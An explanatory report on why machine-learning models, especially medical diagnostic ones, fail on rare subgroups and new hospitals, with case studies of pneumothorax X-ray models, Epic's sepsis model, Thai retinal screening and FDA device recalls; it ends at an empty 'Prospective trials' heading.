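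An arrangement of objects can also cause a failure even when the perception model makes no mistake. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) gives the example of a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector can correctly report every light, and the car may still stop on a motorway because it treats them as signals it must obey. A test that scores only the detected objects would record no error. The paper therefore proposes an extra layer of reasoning that checks for such scenes.

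### Shortcut learning

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that has nothing to do with the object or disease itself. A model may therefore rely on a feature that usually accompanies the object or disease in the development data, which is called shortcut learning, and fail when that feature is absent.

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) retells an anecdote about a model trained to find tanks in photographs of forests. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on clear days, so the model learned to measure brightness. It did well on the held-out photographs, which had the same link between tanks and weather, but no better than chance in use. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates why a random split can't expose a shortcut.

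A medical example shows how training produces one. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. On an X-ray the sign can be a faint line at the lung's edge. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, which is much easier to see. For a yes-or-no classifier with the usual training penalty, the push that each image gives to the model's score is

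p − y

where p is the probability that the model reports and y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. If the drain alone already raises p to 0.99, the push has a size of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an image on which the model is undecided. X-rays with drains then teach the model almost nothing more about the faint line, however many of them the developers add.

A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax will tend to miss patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain, and to raise false alarms for patients who have a drain for another reason. If both combinations are rare in the test set, these errors will barely lower the average score.

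### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this pattern in real data and reported it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). "Hidden stratification" means that one label covers several different groups of patients and nobody has recorded which patients belong to which group. "Lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and partly solid tumours.

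One chest X-ray model was trained on a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions but not for chest drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain. He or she then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent.

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without. The model's alarms were also correct less often without a drain, 60 per cent of the time instead of 90.

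An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so a hospital that bought the model to warn its doctors would mainly need it for untreated patients, the group on whom it performed worst.

The three AUC figures are slightly inconsistent. If all of them used the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The comparison images or the mix of cases must have differed, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The gap also doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, because patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as how visible the collapse is. A more direct test would be to edit the drain out of an X-ray and check whether the model's score falls.

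The same paper reports weak subgroups in two other collections. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13 per cent of the total but, by the paper's figures, about seven of the 12 that the model missed. The model detected 90 per cent of the 38 subtle fractures, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 75 to 97 per cent.

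In the other collection, X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the worst result was for a common subgroup, which a search limited to rare cases would have missed. Degenerative joint disease made up 43 per cent of the abnormal cases, but its AUC was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. The original labels had marked only 60 per cent of these cases as abnormal, so many served as examples of normal joints. Metal implants were much rarer, at 11 per cent, but their AUC was 0.98 because they are easy to see.

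### More data and larger models

A larger data set supplies more examples of rare objects, but with diminishing returns. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between how often a concept occurs in training captions and how well a model recognises it, so each tenfold increase in examples adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Developers can also train on rare concepts more often. In the same paper, a model trained this way recognised rare concepts better than one trained on twice as many samples, and lost almost nothing on common concepts.

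*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models are better at recognising unusual concepts. The study used 37 models that match images with text and 30,752 images of 553 such concepts. Average recognition fell from 74.6 per cent for models released in 2024 to 72.5 per cent for those released in 2025, and it fell in five of the seven concept categories.

This is weak evidence against scale because it compares only two model families, with three versions of one model in the 2024 group and four versions of another in the 2025 group. Comparisons within a family suggest that scale helps. One version of MetaCLIP recognised 62.6 per cent of the images after training on 400 million image–text pairs and 79.0 per cent after training on its developers' full collection. None of the 37 models dates from 2026.

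Larger models may also need fewer examples. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) found that a larger model was better at detecting objects that the researchers had tried to remove from part of its training data. They couldn't rule out that some examples had remained, and adding about 20 image–text pairs was enough for the model to detect toothbrushes much more often. A few missed examples can therefore undermine such an experiment's results, but the finding also suggests that 20 well-chosen images can sometimes make up for a gap in training data.

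It is less clear whether more data helps a model recombine familiar features. Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape, then tested it on combinations left out of training. When each attribute had three possible values, and each value appeared in training with two of the other attribute's three, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent on familiar combinations. On new ones it fell by 27 to 95 per cent, depending on the attribute. With four times as many images of the same combinations, it still fell by 60 to 80 per cent.

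The test with four times the data was severe because each value appeared in only one combination. If every square is red and every circle is blue, no number of pictures can teach a network whether "square" refers to shape or colour. The results were more informative when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of combinations. When training included fewer than 10 per cent of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest was at chance level. Accuracy reached 60 to 80 per cent when training included 25 to 75 per cent of them, and exceeded 90 per cent on most of the data sets when it included more than 75 per cent.

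Their explanation is that varied training leads the network to represent a combination as the sum of its parts:

u(red, circle) = u(red) + u(circle)

Here u is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image. If the rule holds, then u(red, circle) = u(red, square) + u(blue, circle) − u(blue, square), so three familiar combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, two training combinations per value are then enough to determine all the others. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) found that widely used image models follow the rule only partly, and that models that follow it more closely do better on new combinations.

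Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, conclude that increasing the amount of data and the size of the model is enough for compositional generalisation. This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, but in the paper's artificial tasks, more data meant more distinct combinations, which also helped in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues. The number of combinations needed for training grew more slowly than the total number, so a network could learn a very large set of tasks from a small part of it. Generalisation was worse when some components were rare in training or appeared only in isolation from the others.

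Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the size of the data set. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), performance fell as the researchers withheld more combinations, and more data helped only a little.

The best result on real photographs comes from Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. CLIP models match images with captions. Wiedemer and colleagues selected test photographs whose objects had each occurred in a model's training data, but never all together. Given a caption, the models found the right photograph about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Their success depended on the geometric mean of the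 objects' frequencies in the training data, which for two objects is

√(f₁ · f₂)

If one object occurs a million times and the other 100 times, their geometric mean is 10,000. Extra pictures of the rare object would then help much more than extra pictures of the common one, whether or not they show the two together.

Some of the "new" combinations in this test may have occurred in the backgrounds of training images, because the researchers counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it. The test also covered only which objects were present, not how they related to one another, so a model could pass it without being able to distinguish Koopman's two stop-sign scenes, which contain the same objects.

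Relations are probably harder to learn than colours. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". People also leave obvious facts out of captions. Hardly anyone would caption a photograph "a stop sign on a pole that is fixed in the ground", and collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't supply the missing facts.

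Together, these experiments partly show how many kinds of unusual input one repair can fix. If a model represents scenes as sums of their parts, a few pictures of people in yellow raincoats could help it detect them in many new settings. Developers probably need examples of a specific arrangement when the right action depends on it, as with the hand-held stop sign.

### Two faults in one machine

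In machine diagnosis, the effects of combined conditions can fail to simply add up. Suppose a company trains a model on vibration recordings of a gearbox running at 1,500 revolutions per minute (25 per second). Some recordings come from healthy machines, some from machines with a damaged bearing and some from machines with a chipped gear tooth. In deployment, one gearbox develops both faults while running at 900 revolutions per minute, a speed absent from the training data.

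A chipped tooth causes one knock per revolution. A bearing with a damaged outer ring causes a knock each time a ball rolls over the damage. For a simple bearing with N balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, and a shaft turning f times per second, the number of knocks per second is

(N / 2) · f · (1 − d / D)

With eight balls and d/D = 0.2, this is 3.2 knocks per revolution, or 80 per second at the training speed and 48 at the new speed. A model that learned to identify the fault by 80 knocks per second will miss it. The chipped tooth also varies the load on the bearing 15 times a second, so the bearing's knocks strengthen and weaken at that rate. This adds vibrations at 48 − 15 = 33 and 48 + 15 = 63 cycles per second, which neither fault produces alone.

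The model's output format can cause a further error. If its confidences for "healthy", "bearing fault" and "gear fault" must add up to 1, it can't assign high confidence to both faults. It may output only the bearing fault, and a technician may then replace the bearing and restart a machine with a broken gear.

Engineers can remove part of the difficulty by giving the model a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, so that it can report two at once. They can also measure vibration per revolution instead of per second, so that the bearing produces 3.2 knocks per unit at any speed. But the casing's natural resonances don't change with speed, so the recordings will still differ, and the development data still contain no example of the two faults acting on each other. Even a score of 100 per cent on a test set of single faults at 1,500 revolutions per minute would not show whether the model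 can handle two faults at once or a different speed.

### Searching a test set for weak subgroups

If a test set does contain a weak subgroup, testers can look for it in several ways. The simplest is to break the score down by each recorded attribute, such as age, sex or hospital. This misses image characteristics that nobody entered in the clinical records, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes, and it would have missed the chest drains too.

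Testers can instead have experts label more detailed subgroups in advance, but this takes a lot of work and finds only the groups the experts think of. Reading through the errors, as the radiologist did, takes less work but depends on the reader spotting a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which grouped the test images for each label into two to five clusters using the values in the network's last layer before its output. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

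The search worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster and 84 per cent of those in the low-error cluster. For the arm and hand X-rays, the shares of images with implants and joint disease differed by only 3 or 4 percentage points between clusters, so a tester would not have found either group this way.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* gives a general reason why clustering can miss a subgroup. Training encourages a network to discard variation that doesn't matter for the label, such as differences between scanners, so its internal representations may barely reflect them. Any scanner difference that affects the network's output must leave some trace in those representations, but the trace can be too small to form a cluster.

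When the attributes are known but few images have labels, Piratla estimates the accuracy for every combination of attributes using results from similar combinations. If a model does badly at night and badly in rain, the estimate for rainy nights starts low before anyone labels an image of one. This reduces the labelling needed, but the estimates are least reliable for combinations whose effect differs from what the separate attributes suggest, like the two faults in the gearbox.

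### Weak by chance

The main weakness of every such search is that some subgroups look bad by luck. If a model is wrong on 10 per cent of images in every subgroup, and a test set has 750 images spread evenly over the values of the ten factors, then each of the 1,125 pairs of values has 30 images and an average of three errors. The chance of seven or more errors in 30 images is about 2.6 per cent, so the search will find about 29 pairs with an error rate of at least 23 per cent, even though the model has no weak subgroup.

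Dividing the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of comparisons removes most of these false alarms and keeps the chance of even one below 5 per cent. But a pair would then need at least 12 errors in 30 to count as weak, and a pair with a true error rate of 25 per cent would have that many only about one time in 20.

A better method is to search one set of images and check the suspect pairs on another. If each suspect pair must again have at least seven errors in 30 new images, the 29 false alarms fall to about one. A pair with a true error rate of 25 per cent passes both rounds about 43 per cent of the time. This method needs twice as many labelled images, at least for the suspect pairs.

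Choosing the largest gap between clusters causes the same problem. If five clusters of 100 images all have a true error rate of 20 per cent, the best and worst will still differ by about 9 percentage points on average, by chance. Clustering on the network's last layer also tends to separate high scores from low ones, which creates a gap in error rates even if the clusters have no medical meaning. The difference in drains is therefore the persuasive part of the pneumothorax result, because the search didn't use information about drains.

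The radiologist also noticed and measured the drain pattern in the same test set, so the gap in AUC may be somewhat exaggerated. However, the gap is large and has a plausible explanation, which isn't true of most patterns found by searching 1,125 pairs.

Once developers confirm a weak subgroup, they can train the model to perform better on it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes methods that reduce error on the worst-performing group instead of the average error. The standard version requires the groups to be labelled before training.

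### Combinations with no test images

Re-analysing a test set can't reveal a failure on a combination that the set doesn't contain. The radiologist could notice the untreated patients because 20 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had no drain. If the hospital had contributed only X-rays taken after treatment, the AUC would have been about 0.94, and the test set would have had no cases without drains to show the failure.

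If the factors are on a list, testers can see which of the 1,125 pairs have no images and then collect or stage the missing scenes. They cannot cover every full combination this way, since 10,000 images include at most 0.1 per cent of the 9,765,625 possibilities. A list also omits any factor that nobody has thought of, such as chest drains before the radiologist looked at the errors.

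## Distribution shift in diagnostic models at new hospitals and in daily use

A diagnostic model can become much less useful at a new hospital even if its development data included every disease and every kind of scan found there. The simplest cause is label shift, which in this case means a change in the share of patients who are ill. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, 67 per cent of the patients it flags are ill. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share falls to 15 per cent in a clinic where one patient in a hundred is ill.

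The calculation is short in odds:

odds of illness after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in both clinics. It turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1 (67 per cent), and odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99 (15 per cent).

If clinics differ only in how common the illness is, a hospital can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. Suppose a model trained where one patient in ten was ill gives a new patient a 50 per cent chance of illness, or odds of 1 to 1. Where one patient in a hundred is ill, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, which is 11 times lower, so the corrected odds are 1 to 11, or about 8 per cent.

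Usually something else differs too. A model that finds 90 per cent of tumours in patients with symptoms may find a far smaller share in a screening programme, where the tumours are smaller. The correction can't fix this because it assumes that ill patients look the same in both places.

### Hospital and scanner signatures

External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that contributed nothing to its development. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published an early external test that drew wide attention. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, where about 34 per cent of the images showed the disease, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent did.

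A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same institutions, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. A network could tell the first two institutions' images apart more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Ranking the X-rays in their mixed test set by institution alone, without any information about the patients' lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

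Laboratories also stain tissue in slightly different shades. In WILDS, a 2021 set of tests by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, a network for detecting tumours on tissue slides was about 93 per cent accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70 per cent accurate at another hospital.

Developers hoped that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks, would be less sensitive to such differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten of them on tissue slides and found that all ten strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the centre with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy from the representations of every model but one.

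A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without using that information in a diagnosis, so De Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of cancer classifiers built on these models. The classifiers tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. The team's "robustness index" compares how strongly biology and the medical centre determine which slides a model treats as similar. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, which means that biology had more influence than the centre.

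Kömen and colleagues later compared 20 models on slides from 34 centres. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Adjusting the slides' colours and then removing differences between centres from the models' representations did not eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another.

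*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the scanner alone could change foundation models' outputs for the same tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study that also compared the same tissue across scanners. In that study, the AUC stayed largely stable but the models' calibration shifted. Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Neither model size nor training scale reliably predicted robustness in the study. This fits poorly with the correlation that Kömen and colleagues found, although the scanner is only one of the differences between two hospitals.

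AUC can miss such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a new scanner adds 1 to the log-odds the model reports for every slide. The order and the AUC stay the same, but a slide that the model used to give a 27 per cent chance of cancer now gets 50 per cent. If the laboratory sends every slide above 50 per cent for further tests, it will now also send those that used to score between 27 and 50 per cent. A hospital that changes its scanner therefore has to check the threshold as well as the AUC.

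As a remedy, both papers on scanners propose training the model on the same tissue scanned by several machines and penalising it for representing the scans differently. Developers would need these matched scans, and would still have to test whether the training helps with a scanner that was not used in it.

### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

A change of scanner is mainly a covariate shift, so the correct label for any given image stays the same. Piratla attributes the errors that still occur to shortcuts, which are features, such as a hospital's staining colour, that are linked to the disease in only one place. Accuracy at the training hospital therefore predicts accuracy elsewhere to the extent that the model relies on features that are linked to the disease everywhere. Testing at the training hospital can't measure how much the model relies on those features, because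 the shortcuts work there too.

Piratla adds that as the number of places grows, fewer features may work in all of them. A model built to work in any hospital may then be less accurate at a given hospital than one built for it, which is an argument for local adjustment.

Accuracy on familiar data is often a good guide to which of several models will be most accurate on unfamiliar data. John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers in 2021 and found a nearly linear relationship between the two accuracies under many kinds of shift. But the relationship was much weaker for the tissue slides in WILDS, so a hospital choosing between pathology models can't assume that it holds. Even a strong relationship only helps rank the models, and the best one may still be too inaccurate to use.

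Copies of one model that are equally accurate on familiar images can also differ in accuracy on new ones. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained several copies of a network that detects eye disease, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The copies were about equally accurate on images from familiar cameras but varied much more on a type of camera left out of training, so their scores on familiar cameras gave no basis for choosing between them.

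A single external test provides evidence about one hospital. If a model performs acceptably at ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still perform unacceptably at up to 26 per cent of hospitals, according to the exact form of the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. Testing thousands of patients at each hospital wouldn't lower that limit, because it depends on the number of hospitals. The hospitals in published studies are also mostly large academic ones rather than a random sample.

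### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a diagnostic model moving between hospitals is a warning system for sepsis, an often fatal reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to US hospitals, developed the model on data from three health systems and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

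In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent).

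The model therefore caught 843 cases. About 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with about 7 per cent of all stays. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not already received timely antibiotics, so doctors would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one such case.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of this version gave AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the AUCs of Epic's other prediction tools also varied widely in independent studies and were lower than Epic's own figures.

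Part of the gap at Michigan came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise about when sepsis began. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. A drop of 0.09 in AUC between two hospitals could therefore come entirely from their using different definitions.

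Epic released that later version in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. They used one definition of sepsis throughout and set each system's alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of the cases.

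| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 per cent of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. However, every site had adjusted the new version to its own historical records before using it, so the improvement could have come from a better design, local training or both.

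The new version's results also varied widely between sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If it had been as common as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Alert thresholds didn't transfer between sites. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

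The last column of the table covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so Wong and colleagues left them out. Counting them as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught at Michigan from 60 per cent to about 42. A warning might not have helped many of these patients, since doctors were already treating them for infection. But a hospital that reads only the AUC won't learn that the model has no reliable score for up to three in ten of its sepsis patients.

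Differences in patients probably explain much of the variation in AUC. In the Massachusetts data, patients went home from the emergency department after 68 per cent of visits, and most of them were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits, using the definition on which the model was trained, but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital with many short visits can therefore report a high AUC even if the model is no better at judging patients on its wards. Wong and colleagues similarly found weaker results at the two university hospitals that treat the most complex cases.

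### Changes over time

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional shifts, which come from moving a model to a new hospital, from operational shifts, which happen over time within one hospital, such as new staff, new procedures or a new disease. A hospital can look for an institutional shift before it starts using the model by running it on the hospital's past records. Those records can't reveal an operational shift that hasn't happened yet, so the hospital has to keep checking.

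COVID-19 caused an operational shift in many hospitals at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the first Epic model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained of too many alerts.

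Hospitals had also cancelled routine operations and sent healthier patients home, so the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634. If all 953 patients with a daily alert had stayed, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 14 per cent. The rest of the increase must come from additional alerts. The daily number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, to 1,363.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct in the sense that the patients were very ill. But hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial infections, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment.

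Gradual decline in performance isn't inevitable. Dutta and colleagues trained the second version of their large system on visits from the first five months of 2023 and found no decline in its weekly results between March and August 2024, although less than six months of observation can't rule out later changes.

### How treatment changes the data

When doctors act on a model's alerts, they change the records used to evaluate it. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and the model flags 60 of them along with 140 others. Its sensitivity is 60 per cent, and 30 per cent of its alerts are correct. If doctors then treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of them, the records will show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 30. The measured sensitivity falls to 43 per cent and the share of correct alerts to 15 per cent, because the 30 alerts that helped doctors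 prevent sepsis are counted as false alarms. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

The error can also make the model look better than it is. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if signs of organ failure coincided with an order for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 20 of the 140 other patients have organ failure from another cause, and the alert leads their doctors to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution. Under this definition, they would count as sepsis cases that the model predicted. If the alerts prevented no sepsis, the measured sensitivity would be 67 per cent, and 40 per cent of the alerts would seem correct.

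Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found that the sepsis rate at each site was about the same as before the new model, which makes a large effect less likely. But the first model was already raising alerts during that earlier period, so the earlier rates don't show what the records would have looked like without any model.

The model's inputs can also include treatment. The first version seems to have used orders for antibiotics and similar drugs in its score. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, cited by Hellmeier and colleagues, found it fairly easy to build models that seem to predict well but do little more than pick up doctors' judgement from their actions.

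A hospital can avoid the first two problems by running the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this in Massachusetts. To address the third problem, they counted only scores from before doctors acted. Under the definition used for training, the AUC did not fall when they left out scores that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores that came after a test for lactic acid, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Some of that drop may reflect a different group of patients rather than a less useful model, since another measure, which rises with the share of ill patients, improved from 0.24 to 0.38.

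Running a model silently is easiest before a hospital depends on its alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals were using them to treat patients. Once a hospital depends on alerts, the clearest way to find out whether they help is to assign them at random.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Unlike the Epic studies, which measured a model's scores, a field study in Thailand looked at the clinics where nurses used an eye-screening system. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, and a reply could take ten weeks. Google's model had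 been more than 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests and could return a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, visiting regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In the first six months, the system did not grade 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses often had to take photographs in badly lit rooms while screening dozens of patients an hour. The share of rejected images ranged from 8 to 39 per cent, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

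Declining to grade an unreadable image is correct, but the clinics then had to send each patient whose image was rejected to a specialist on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses were frustrated when the rejected image was of an eye that looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking or editing the image. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

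An image rejection rate that is tolerable in a laboratory can overwhelm a national screening programme. Thailand aimed to screen 60 per cent of its diabetic patients each year, or about 2.7 million people. If one in five had to see a specialist because of an unreadable image, each of the 200 specialists would get about 2,700 extra patients a year. The developers could have estimated this extra load if they had first collected ordinary photographs from the clinics, but not from accuracy figures based only on readable images.

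The study mainly examined how people worked with the system and wasn't designed to measure diagnostic accuracy. A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The model detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who checked its images. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. The system referred 31.5 per cent of all patients, some because their images were unreadable.

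The better results apply to a selected group, because the study excluded people with previous retinal surgery or laser treatment, certain other eye diseases, or eyes that the nurses couldn't photograph. It therefore provides little evidence about unusual eyes. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called its benefits for patient care "implied but unproven", partly because a patient who is referred faster may still find no specialist available. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model worldwide, which shows that clinics can use it on a large scale but doesn't measure how many people kept their sight because of it.

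### Recalls and monitoring after release

If models often fail in rare states after release, some of those failures should appear in official records. In a 2025 study, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

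About 6 per cent of the devices therefore had a recall, but this is not a failure rate, because a recall can be anything from a software update to the removal of a product, and nobody knows how many patients each device examined. A failure also has to be noticed before it can lead to a recall. A missed fracture in a patient with unusual anatomy looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and the doctor may never learn that the model did worse on such patients. The count also excludes software that the FDA hasn't authorised. Epic released its first sepsis model without authorisation, so the results at Michigan could not have added to the count.

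Reports of harm are also poorly suited to detecting distribution shift. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions connected with their devices. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues reviewed these reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded in 2025 that the system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The system suits failures that someone can see and date, such as a pump breaking, but a model that gradually misses more cases after a change of scanner produces no such event.

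The FDA has begun to ask for more information about how devices perform after release. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that developers explain in their applications how they will monitor a device for changes in its inputs and results. A December 2022 law also lets the agency approve a plan for future updates together with the device, and the agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024. A plan must state what may change and how the developer will test each change. Retraining within those limits then needs no new application. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, which suggests that it didn't consider the methods settled.

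Hellmeier and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes medical AI, propose that hospitals repeat the validation at fixed intervals, after any safety incident or change of equipment, and whenever automatic checks detect a change in the inputs or outputs. If results have declined, the manufacturer would retrain the model on the hospital's data. They note that this works only if the hospital can obtain confirmed diagnoses at reasonable cost, and that there may be too few cases of rare conditions.

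To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in a model's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent, a hospital needs about 85 confirmed cases. Collecting them takes about three months if the hospital sees 30 patients with the disease each month, but about 21 years if it sees four a year. Hospitals can pool their cases, but then a problem that affects only one of them, such as a new scanner, has less effect on the pooled result.

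### Prospective trials

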